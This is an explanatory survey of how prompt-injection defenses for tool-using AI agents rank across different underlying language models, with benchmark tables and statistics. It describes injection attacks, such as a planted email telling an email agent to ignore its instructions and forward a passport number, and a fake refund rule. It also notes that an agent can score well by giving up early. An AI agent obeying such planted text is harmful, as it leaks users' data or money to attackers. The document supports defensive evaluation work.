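# Whether Agent Safety Defense Rankings Stay Stable Across Underlying Language Models

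## What is ranked when agent defenses are compared

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. Software runs the model in a loop and turns its outputs into actions, such as sending an email or booking a hotel. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and attackers plant instructions in that text to take control of the agents. Researchers have proposed many defenses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 41 papers on the subject up to October 2025. Such papers usually include a table that compares several defenses on particular language models, often only one or two. Readers tend to take the order in the table as a fact about the defenses, but it may not hold on other models, and most people who deploy an agent will change models sooner or later.

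### An agent, its model and its scaffold

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an email assistant that a user asks to summarize the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The assistant's software sends this request to a language model, along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to read the inbox, written as a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. The software executes the call, adds the returned messages to what the model has already seen, and asks the model for the next step. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

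The underlying model, which many papers call the backbone, is the language model that chooses each step the agent takes. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that manages prompts, memory and tool calls. Developers can often replace the underlying model without changing the scaffold.

Now suppose an attacker sent one of the unread messages, and it contains instructions for the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the user's passport number to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. Separators mark where a tool's output begins, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, with no isolation of privileges between trusted and untrusted parts. If the model treats the planted text as a command, it outputs a call to the email tool, which the scaffold carries out. According to a report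 cited by He and colleagues, Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to an attack of this type, in which a single email could extract data without the user clicking anything.

### Four places to put a defense

A defense is any measure a developer adds to an agent to stop unsafe actions. *ActGuard* (2026), a paper that introduces a defense of the same name, sorts existing defenses into four families by where they act.

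The simplest defenses, such as spotlighting, change only the prompt. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of spotlighting in which the scaffold wraps every tool response in special brackets. The system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between those brackets, but nothing forces the model to comply.

Filters and detectors inspect outside text before the model reads it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, scores each tool response. If the score crosses a threshold, the scaffold replaces the entire response with a notice that it has omitted the data. In the email example, this would remove the attacker's message along with every legitimate message that the same call returned.

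Some defenses change the model through extra training. SecAlign++ pairs a response to a legitimate instruction with a response to an injected one, and trains the model to prefer the first. It also gives untrusted text its own role in the conversation format, so the model can learn to treat that text as data.

The remaining family enforces rules in software. CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside content, and checks actions against policies kept outside the model. If the plan is to read messages and draft replies, the planted sentence cannot add a step that forwards a passport number. Fixing the steps in advance hurts performance when the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way.

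Papers do not always place a defense in the same family. One simple defense, the tool filter, has the model list the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data, and then withholds the rest. *ActGuard* classifies it as a prompt defense, while Wang and colleagues group it with the defenses that act on execution. More important for rankings, the families depend on the underlying model to different degrees. Spotlighting works only to the extent that the model heeds the brackets. A separate classifier classifies a given text the same way whichever model drives the agent, although the effect of a missed attack still depends on that model.

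### From attack attempts to a ranking table

Most of the comparisons use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 ordinary user tasks. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 test cases, and the four environments together give 629. Later versions are larger; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see, for instance, whether the agent sent the email. This avoids using a language model as judge, which might be fooled by the same injection that fooled the agent.

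Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injection and without harmful side effects. (Some later papers count any completed user task here.) Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For a defense d on a model m, it is

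ASR(d, m) = k / N,

where N is the number of test cases and k the number of successful attacks. The two letters in the brackets are easy to lose sight of once the number stands in a table.

To build a table comparing defenses, researchers fix the model, benchmark and attack texts, then run the whole set once per defense. He et al., for example, average the attack success rate (ASR) over four attack templates. For each model, they bold the best value in each column and underline the second best. The figures below come from *ActGuard*, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, and were measured on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and 560 attack cases. The ranks are calculated from the published numbers.

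| Defense | ASR | Rank by ASR | Utility under attack | Rank by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 1 | 0.00% | 8 |
| ProtectAI | 1.43% | 2 (tie) | 0.89% | 7 |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 2 (tie) | 3.21% | 6 |
| ActGuard | 2.14% | 4 | 47.50% | 1 |
| DRIFT | 3.57% | 5 | 19.11% | 4 |
| Tool filter | 5.89% | 6 | 5.36% | 5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 34.82% | 7 | 38.39% | 2 |
| Spotlighting | 48.21% | 8 | 35.18% | 3 |
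| No defense | 51.07% | – | 35.36% | – |

CaMeL stops every attack here but completes none of the users' tasks, and the two filters come close to the same result. CaMeL does far better on AgentDojo, where He and colleagues measured about 42% utility under attack with Gemini-2.5 Flash. Dhouib and colleagues explain that ASR alone is misleading because an agent that stops calling tools or gives up early gives the attacker fewer openings, so it scores well while failing at its job. The ranking of defenses therefore depends on which column the reader sorts by, or on how much utility the reader would trade for a lower ASR.

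Small gaps between defenses may also be unreliable. With 560 cases, 1.43% is eight successful attacks and 2.14% is twelve, so four attacks separate a shared second place from fourth. The defense with the best balance is also the one the paper introduces, as in *AttriGuard* and *RAISED*. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defenses looked effective in their first evaluation but proved limited once other researchers tried different data and attacks.

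### Two ways to read the table

A company might pick a defense for its email assistant from a table like this one, then move the assistant to a new model a year later. Whether that defense is still the right choice depends on what the table measured.

One view is that a defense has a strength of its own, which carries over from one model to another. The ASR would still vary by model. Debenedetti and colleagues ran the same attack against ten undefended models, and it succeeded in about 1% of cases on the most resistant and 48% on the least. On this view, such differences raise or lower the ASR of every defense but don't change their ranking. The company can keep its defense when it changes models, and it needs a new test only to learn how much risk remains. The view is most plausible for rules enforced in software. A rule that forbids email to unknown addresses blocks the message whichever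 model tries to send it.

The other view is that a defense has a strength only when paired with a particular model. For example, putting brackets around untrusted text helps if the model learned in training to respect them, and another model may not have. He et al. describe the robustness of prompt defenses and detectors as "often model-dependent"; one detector, MELON, let through 0.26% of attacks on Gemini-2.5 Flash and 10.46% on Llama3.3-70B. If this pattern is general, the company's table stopped applying when the company changed models. The defense it rejected might now be the better one (a rank reversal), and the company can find out only by testing the leading candidates again on the new model.

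*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends testing each defense on the model it will protect rather than assuming that results generalize. The evidence for this advice is thin, since the study tested its defenses on two small chat models with 20 prompts each. Retesting is still a sensible precaution, because an unnecessary test wastes some time and money, while wrongly relying on an old ranking may leave the agent exposed.

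Defenses that rely on extra training don't fit either view well. SecAlign++ produces a modified model, so a company that switches models has no defense until somebody repeats the training, though the training recipe could carry over. He and colleagues left these defenses out of their main table because fine-tuning is sensitive to data and settings, and a poor retraining on a new model would make the method look worse than it is. They instead tested the versions that the original developers had released, on the models those developers had chosen.

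A table also holds other things fixed besides the underlying model. *INFUSE* (2026) moved 456 successful attacks to a different scaffold, where 102 of them (22.4%) still worked. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models by ASR and found that 44.9% of all pairs swapped order when the same malicious text was placed in a tool's description instead of its output. Both results concern the order of models rather than of defenses, but they suggest that no ASR should be read as the property of a single component.

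### How many models stand behind a table

Results from one model cannot distinguish between the two views. Adding a second model allows only one check of whether each pair of defenses changes order. Published comparisons rarely use many more than two models.

Debenedetti et al. attacked ten models without defenses, but compared their four defenses only on GPT-4o. Wang et al. reviewed the field and tested eight defenses, only on GPT-4o-mini. He et al. ran their own defense on four models, but compared it with ten rivals on only two, Gemini-2.5 Flash and Llama3.3-70B. Dhouib et al. also used two main models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano, with a third in an appendix. *ActGuard* uses three models, as does *ROPE* (2026) for its AgentDojo results. Both sets include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the two papers together cover fewer than six models. *AutoDojo* (2026) is broader, with ten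 defenses tested on five models from four families and a few more models in its appendices.

Cost is part of the reason. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its low price. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of running the 629 cases once on GPT-4o at about $35. At that price, testing ten defenses on five models would cost about $1,750, before repeats and the extra model calls some defenses need. In measurements by He and colleagues, CaMeL used more than ten times as many input tokens on Gemini as the undefended agent.

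Defenses are also hard to compare on strong models, because a defense can reduce attack success only where attacks succeed without it. *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models. Dhouib and colleagues likewise found that AgentDojo's attacks succeeded only 5.8% of the time on Qwen3.8-27B with no defense. Such a low rate leaves little room for one defense to beat another, and it gives authors a reason to compare defenses on models that the benchmarks' standard attacks still work on, whether or not people deploy those models.

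## When a defense's effect depends on the model

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a drug interacts with sex if it helps men more than it helps women. Whether a defense ranking carries over to a new model depends on how defenses and models interact, and much of the theory for studying such interactions comes from medical research.

### Main effects and interactions

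An ASR in a table is measured on one set of attack attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the population of attacks and on what counts as success. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the ASRs measure them accurately. Suppose both conditions hold, and let p(d, m) be the probability that an attack succeeds against model m with defense d.

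Percentages are awkward to compare across models. A defense that removes 20 percentage points on one model can't do so on a model where only 10% of attacks succeed to begin with. Analysts therefore often use the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 when p is 50%, −1.39 when p is 20% and −2.94 when p is 5%. On this scale, three terms add up to the result:

log-odds of p(d, m) = M(m) + D(d) + I(d, m).

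M(m) is the log-odds of attack success on model m with no defense. D(d) is the main effect of the defense, meaning the average change in log-odds it produces across the models under study. I(d, m) is the defense-by-model interaction, or how far the change on model m departs from that average. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use an equation of this kind to study how scaffolds affect rankings of models. (Item response models, which estimate the latent strength of each defense, also include the difficulty of each attack.)

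To compare defenses A and B on one model, subtract B's equation from A's. M(m) appears in both and cancels:

log-odds of p(A, m) − log-odds of p(B, m) = [D(A) − D(B)] + [I(A, m) − I(B, m)].

The difference in main effects, D(A) − D(B), is the same on every model. If there is no interaction, A beats B on all models or on none, however much the models differ in their undefended ASR. The true order can change only if the interaction favors the weaker defense on some model by more than the main effects favor the stronger one. (The order in a published table can also change by chance.)

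M(m) cancels only when both defenses run on the same models. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports an average effect for each defense but cautions that the averages cover different sets of models, because not every defense is available for every model. A defense available only for models that already resist attacks has little room to lower the ASR, so its average drop in percentage points would be small even if the defense works well.

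### Interactions that leave the order intact

An interaction between defense and model doesn't have to change the ranking of defenses. Suppose defense A halves the ASR of every model and B cuts it to a third. On a model with an undefended ASR of 60%, A leaves 30% and B leaves 20%, a gap of 10 points. On a model that starts at 10%, they leave 5% and 3.3%, a gap of less than 2 points. B ranks higher on both models under either measure, even though the effects depend heavily on the model when measured in percentage points and not at all when measured as ratios to the undefended ASR.

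*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found roughly this pattern for a multi-layer defense. Without the defense, ASRs ranged from 61.4% on Claude 2.1 to 82.3% on Mistral 7B. The defense lowered ASR by more percentage points on the more vulnerable models, but the relative reduction was similar across models. All of these models were easy to attack when undefended, so the result is weak evidence about resistant models.

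Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two factors and some noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm. A removable interaction can't reverse an average effect, because changing the scale changes the gaps between values but not their order.

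Statisticians call an interaction quantitative if it changes only the size of an effect, and qualitative if it reverses the effect. Berrington de González and Cox give an example of a reversal from the Million Women Study. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had a higher risk of endometrial cancer than non-users (relative risk 1.54). Among obese women, users had a lower risk (0.67). Berrington de González and Cox consider such reversals relatively rare, but their examples are mostly from epidemiology, and language models may differ more than patients do. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (2020) also counts an interaction as qualitative when an effect exists in one group and is absent in another. An example would be defense A beating defense B on one model and tying with it on another.

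Quantitative interactions can still affect the choice of defense. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that if the choice depends only on which treatment works better, only a reversal threatens a single recommendation for everyone. If the choice also depends on drawbacks or a minimum worthwhile benefit, a difference in the size of the effect can change it too. For example, a defense might remove two-thirds of successful attacks but make the agent fail at a tenth of its tasks. A company might accept those failures to lower the ASR from 60% to 20%, but probably not to lower it from 1% to 0.3%.

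### A reversal on two models

The order does reverse in the following invented example. The numbers in brackets are changes in log-odds compared with no defense.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60% | 10% |
| Defense A | 30% (−1.25) | 4% (−0.98) |
| Defense B | 20% (−1.79) | 8% (−0.25) |

Defense B is better on model X and defense A is better on model Y, because A's effect is about the same on both models while B's is strong on X and weak on Y. The main effects are nearly equal, at −1.12 for A and −1.02 for B, a difference of 0.10 in A's favor. The interaction favors B by 0.64 on X and A by 0.64 on Y, so B leads by 0.54 on X and A leads by 0.74 on Y.

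The choice of scale doesn't change how the two defenses rank within one model. Because both start from the same undefended ASR, the defense with the lower ASR also has the larger percentage-point reduction, the lower ratio to the undefended ASR and the larger drop in log-odds. The choice starts to matter when the two models' results are combined into one score.

| Combined score | A | B | Better |
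|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 17% | 14% | B |
| Mean reduction in percentage points | 18 | 21 | B |
| Geometric mean of ratio to undefended ASR | 0.45 | 0.52 | A |
| Mean change in log-odds | −1.12 | −1.02 | A |

B has the lower mean ASR because it leads by 10 points on model X and trails by only 4 on model Y. A has the lower geometric mean, which depends on ratios, because B lets through two-thirds as many attacks as A on model X but twice as many on model Y.

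Mean ASR is more useful to a company that runs both models and expects equal numbers of attacks on each, because it predicts how many attacks would succeed in total. Out of 200 attacks, 28 would succeed under B and 34 under A. The ratio is more useful to someone who treats the two models as examples and wants to know what share of attacks a defense typically stops.

The same split occurs in published data. *AutoDojo* ran 389 fixed attacks against two filters, the classifier ProtectAI and DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text.

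| Model | No defense | ProtectAI | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4% | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI has a lower ASR than DataFilter on the two most vulnerable models, but a higher one on the other three. The mean ASR over all five models, calculated from these figures, is lower for ProtectAI (4.5%) than for DataFilter (6.0%). The geometric mean of the ratios is uninformative when a defense has an ASR of zero, as DataFilter does on Claude-Haiku-4.5. Over the other four models, it is slightly lower for DataFilter (0.16) than for ProtectAI (0.18).

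DataFilter leads by only 9 to 11 attacks out of 389 on each of the three models where it leads. *AutoDojo* reports no confidence intervals and treats only large gaps as findings, so the reversal is plausible but not settled. The order by benign utility is the same on all five models, with the agent completing more ordinary tasks with DataFilter than with ProtectAI.

### Floor effects

Only one of the 389 attacks succeeded on undefended Claude-Haiku-4.5, so a defense could prevent at most one. Spotlighting, PIGuard, DataFilter and Progent all have a 0.0% attack success rate on this model, but they range from 0.0% to 51.7% on GPT-4o-mini. Because of this floor effect, a good defense and a nearly useless one get the same score when attacks hardly ever succeed without a defense.

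Small tests make the problem worse. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested 20 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking environment on Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a defense, none succeeded on either model. With zero successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With zero in 389 attempts, that limit falls to about 0.8%. When *aiAuthZ* added spotlighting to Gemini 3 Flash, two of the 20 attacks succeeded, which is too few to tell whether spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

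Telling two defenses apart takes many more attacks when the ASR is low. Suppose defense A halves the ASR and defense B cuts it to a quarter. On a model with an undefended ASR of 60%, a standard calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 120 attacks per defense. On a model with an undefended ASR of 1%, it requires about 9,400, many times the size of AgentDojo.

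A tie at the floor is thus hard to interpret. If A beats B by 10 points on a weak model and ties with it on a strong one, B may really be as good as A on the strong model, or the attacks may have been too weak to show a difference. Switching to log-odds doesn't solve this, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds. Hardy and colleagues model each success and failure instead of the percentages, because common approximations are especially misleading near 0% and 100%. That avoids a distorted estimate, but it can't reveal a difference that the attacks were too weak to show.

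### Reasons to expect an interaction, or none

There are plausible arguments on both sides. Each is a hypothesis that researchers need to test by changing only the model.

One reason to expect a defense's effect to depend on the model is that models obey system prompts to different degrees. If a model processes safety instructions and attacks through the same attention mechanism, as *Parallax* (2026) argues, a defense written in the prompt is only as strong as the model's tendency to prioritize the system prompt. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested defenses of this type on five models, with 100 trials per condition. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of executing the unwanted tool call fell from 100% to 1%, and three other models reached 0%. The paper nevertheless concludes that developers must validate such defenses on each model. A fair test of the hypothesis would be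 to check whether prompt defenses help most on models that do well in separate tests of obedience to system prompts.

Each model family is also trained on its own chat format, with markers for where a message begins and who wrote it. StruQ, a defense that *INFUSE* describes, trains a model to use delimiters to tell instructions from data. If familiarity with the markers matters, putting a defense in a model's native format should change how well it works, even when the wording stays the same.

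Geng and colleagues point out that OpenAI already trains GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to resist prompt injection. A defense that reminds the model to ignore planted instructions may add little to this training, while a defense that restricts which addresses the agent can email would keep its value. Which of the two ranks higher could therefore depend on whether the model has had this training. Even with it, 58.6% of *AutoDojo*'s fixed attacks succeeded on undefended GPT-4o-mini, so a defense still has plenty of room to help.

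The main reason to expect no interaction between defense and model is that some defenses enforce their rules in software. *aiAuthZ* puts a gateway on a separate machine, where it checks every tool call against a policy the agent can't alter. The paper tested 15 models on up to eight attack scenarios each, and counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the dangerous call in any of five runs. The success rate ranged from 0% on Fable 5 to 75% on Qwen3 Max without the gateway, and was 0% on every model with it. The paper concedes that this is unsurprising, because the policy forbade the tools the attacks needed.

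*SecureGARD* (2026), another defense that enforces rules outside the model, also had an ASR of 0% on all five models tested. However, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%, depending on the model. If two such defenses both reach 0%, ASR can't rank them, so the choice between them depends on utility, which varies with the model.

The order may also stay stable because all models share a weakness. If every model confuses instructions with data in a similar way, a defense aimed at that confusion should help all of them similarly. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* gives this explanation for the similar relative reductions it reports across models. The explanation predicts a constant ratio of defended to undefended ASR, so a test that includes models with a low undefended ASR could easily disprove it.

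### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings, such as the order of the same defenses on two models. It goes through every possible pair of defenses and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With n defenses, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) relates tau to the number of swaps between neighbors needed to turn one ranking into the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs agree. Floor effects produce many ties, which pull tau towards zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends tau-b, which corrects for ties.

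The ten defenses in *AutoDojo* form 45 pairs. Under fixed attacks, 32 pairs keep their order between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, nine reverse, and four are tied on one of the models. That gives a tau of 0.51, or 0.54 with the correction for ties. Tau suits a researcher who wants to know whether a whole ranking holds on another model, or a company drawing up a shortlist, but it gives a swap between the two worst defenses as much weight as a swap between the two best. A weighted version gives more weight to pairs near the top.

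Top-choice agreement is the share of model pairs on which the same defense comes first. It suits a company that will install just one defense. In *AutoDojo*'s fixed-attack results, PIGuard scores 0.0% on all five models, so it is always first or tied for first, although the rest of the order changes. (Its low utility may still rule it out.)

*STRABLE* (2026), which compares machine learning methods for tables of data, shows why the winner can be easier to identify than the full order. Random errors in picking the winner depend on the gap between the best and second-best methods, whereas errors in the full ranking depend on the smallest gap between any two. More test cases reduce both kinds of error, but they don't remove a real interaction between defense and model, so the better defense would still be different for models X and Y after a million attacks.

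A company choosing between defenses A and B for a model it hasn't seen needs the probability that A beats B on a new model. This is the share of models, in the population the company cares about, on which A has the lower attack success rate. Suppose A's lead in log-odds is normally distributed across models with a mean of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5, A beats B on about 84% of new models. If it is 1.0, A beats B on about 69%.

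Estimating this probability takes many models. ProtectAI beat DataFilter on two of five models, which suggests a probability of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Running more attacks on the same five models would barely narrow it.

### Choosing for a known model or a future one

A company that has settled on a model should compare defenses on that model. The interaction between defense and model is part of what it wants to measure, so an average over other models is only a rough guide. In the invented example, a company using model Y should pick defense A, even though B has the lower mean ASR.

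A company choosing a defense for models not yet released can't measure in advance how the defense will interact with them, so it needs to know each defense's average effect across models and how much that effect varies. It might prefer A for a different reason, because A's effect hardly changed between the two models while B's nearly disappeared on one of them. Hardy and colleagues draw a similar distinction for scaffolds. The fit between a particular model and scaffold matters to someone buying the complete system, but it is a source of error for someone ranking models in general.

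Predictions about future models also depend on which models researchers have tested. Berrington de González and Cox discuss the same problem in medical trials at several centers. The centers are seldom a random sample from any meaningful population, and if there are only a few, estimates of how much the effect varies between them are fragile. The two suggest that it may be wiser in that case to list each center's results separately. Language models are an even less random sample, because many come from the same few developers, and developers may have trained new models on attacks that broke older ones.

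Similarity between models may offer a way around this. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied defenses for chat models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers. Each defense was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers picked the best of 220 such examples, then tried it on the other models. They also measured how similarly the models responded to a set of questions. A defense chosen on one model helped another less when the two models were less alike.

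Borrowing the defense from the most similar model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for a defense from a model by the same provider. This advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9 when a language model judged the answers instead of a keyword search, with reductions of 22.1 and 21.2 points. Three well-chosen models provided at least 93% of the benefit of all 23.

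Using these refusal examples as a defense cut the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73% to 41%, by the keyword measure. Helm and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of defense. Even where the method works, it needs responses from the new model, so a company can use it only once that model is available.

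## Controlled comparisons of defenses that work through the model

The cleanest way to test whether a defense ranking holds across models is to change only the model and keep the defenses, attacks and scaffold fixed. This section applies that test to prompt defenses and trained defenses, which both depend on the model behaving as intended.

### Four prompts on five models

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the agent's current task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's records allow a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false rule that adds $175 for repairs. An agent that believes the rule refunds $1,074.99, using a tool call that the task required anyway. The benchmark has 90 such cases and 1,433 attacks. Each attack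 ran once for every combination of model and defense.

Four of the defenses are prompts. One is spotlighting, and another, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result. A generic trust prompt tells the model to rank the system configuration first, the user's instructions second, and anything a tool returns last. A tailored trust prompt also explains who the parties are in each environment and whose records count. The table gives the ASR on each model.

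| Defense | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 17.4% | 20.6% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Spotlighting | 22.1% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| Generic trust prompt | 20.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Sandwiching | 16.6% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Tailored trust prompt | 17.1% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 7.5% |

On four of the five models, the tailored prompt performs best, followed by sandwiching, the generic prompt and spotlighting. On DeepSeek, the first two change places. DeepSeek and each of the other four models therefore rank five of the six pairs of defenses in the same order and one in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The other six pairs of models have a tau of 1, so the average over all ten is 0.87.

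If the order on each model were random, at least four of the five models would share an order only about once in 2,900 tries. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because all five models faced the same attacks, so a quirk of the attack set could favor one prompt on every model.

Some of the gaps are too small to trust. Zhang and colleagues give confidence intervals for averages over the five models but not for single models. Sandwiching lowered the average ASR by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.1 to 8.3). A gap on a single model is probably less certain than that, so it seems reasonable to disregard any gap below 2 points. That removes seven of the 30 gaps (six pairs of defenses on five models), including the one that reverses, which is sandwiching's lead of 0.5 points on DeepSeek, or seven attacks out of 1,433. Within each pair, the remaining 23 gaps all favor the same defense.

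### The size of the effect varies more than the order

The order hardly changes, but the prompts work much better on some models than on others. The next table, calculated from the same results, shows the share of successful attacks that each prompt eliminated.

| Defense | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 5% | −1% | 10% | 27% | 9% |
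| Generic trust prompt | 11% | 26% | 32% | 52% | 14% |
| Sandwiching | 28% | 41% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Tailored trust prompt | 26% | 55% | 54% | 75% | 42% |

The tailored prompt eliminated about a quarter of successful attacks on DeepSeek (−0.38 in log-odds) and three-quarters on Sonnet 4.5 (−1.47). This interaction is large but quantitative, meaning that the size of the effect depends on the model while the order of the defenses stays almost the same.

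*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* found that its multi-layer defense gave similar relative reductions across older, easily attacked models. The result above also shows that this similarity does not extend to newer models with single prompts, where relative reductions vary widely.

Undefended ASR doesn't explain the variation. Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 start at similar levels, yet the generic trust prompt eliminated 52% of successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 and 14% on GLM-5. The agents' behavior partly explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues had another language model label 442 runs for each model. Without a defense, Sonnet 4.5 openly argued against the planted text in 44.3% of runs and ignored it in 43.4%. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, raised the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 ignored the text to 71.0%. For GLM-5, that share rose only from 61.5% to 69.7%.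 Sandwiching apparently kept Sonnet 4.5 on its task more effectively than it did GLM-5.

In this comparison, the agents had no system message unless a defense supplied one, so the effect of spotlighting and the trust prompts may come partly from having any system message at all. The tailored prompt also states the principles Zhang and colleagues used to build their cases, and they warn that its results may not carry over to other settings. Its first place on four models is therefore weaker evidence than the order of the other three defenses.

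Which defense ranks first also depends on the type of attack. For attacks that instruct the agent to do something, the most common kind in earlier benchmarks, sandwiching beat the tailored prompt on DeepSeek, Kimi and Sonnet 4 by three to six attacks out of 262. The two defenses were one attack apart on the other two models. For attacks that make a false claim about the current situation, the tailored prompt did better on all five models, by 3 to 6 points. A different mix of attacks could therefore change which defense ranks first on several models at once.

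### Adding five other defenses

Zhang and colleagues also tested five defenses that remove suspicious text or check tool calls, including CaMeL and two versions of DRIFT. With these included, the defenses rank as follows by ASR, where 1 is the lowest ASR.

| Defense | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DRIFT, text removal only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
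| DRIFT, full | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Tailored trust prompt | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ARGUS | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Sandwiching | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Generic trust prompt | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Spotlighting | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Progent | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Nine defenses form 36 pairs. Three of those pairs are in opposite orders on DeepSeek and Kimi, which gives a tau of (33 − 3) / 36 = 0.83. Among the four models other than Sonnet 4.5, tau ranges from 0.78 to 0.94. The ranking on Sonnet 4.5 differs more from the others, and its tau is 0.39 with DeepSeek, 0.44 with Kimi, 0.50 with Sonnet 4 and 0.56 with GLM-5. The ranking on Sonnet 4 is closer to those on the other companies' models than to the one on its successor, Sonnet 4.5.

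Eleven pairs of defenses change order between DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5, but only three have a gap of at least 2 points on both models. All three involve the tailored prompt, which did worse than ARGUS and both versions of DRIFT on DeepSeek but better than them on Sonnet 4.5. For example, the tailored prompt had an ASR of 17.1% on DeepSeek, compared with 7.8% for DRIFT's text removal. On Sonnet 4.5, its ASR was 2.8%, compared with 5.2% for text removal.

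The ranking reverses because the tailored prompt's ASR depended heavily on the model, while text removal left an ASR between 5.0% and 7.8% on all five models. The prompt can therefore beat text removal on one model and lose to it on another. The gaps on Sonnet 4.5 are 2.4 to 3.2 points, so another set of cases might not reproduce these reversals.

### Prompts for agents that use a terminal

The *Beyond Instruction Override* agents call tools built for each environment. The agents in *INFUSE* instead type commands into a terminal, and the attacks come from files, settings and program output. The benchmark compares three defenses that work through the model:

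- Instructional hardening puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only that text, and repeats the reminder after everything the agent reads.
- Delimiter isolation works like spotlighting, with markers that name the source of each piece of outside text.
- Input transformation has a language model rewrite outside text as neutral information before the agent reads it.

The test used 20 attacks on up to ten tasks, which the researchers chose because undefended agents were most vulnerable on them. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Without a defense, the mean attack success rate was 58.2%. Hardening lowered it to 14.3%, delimiters to 25.7% and rewriting to 41.9%.

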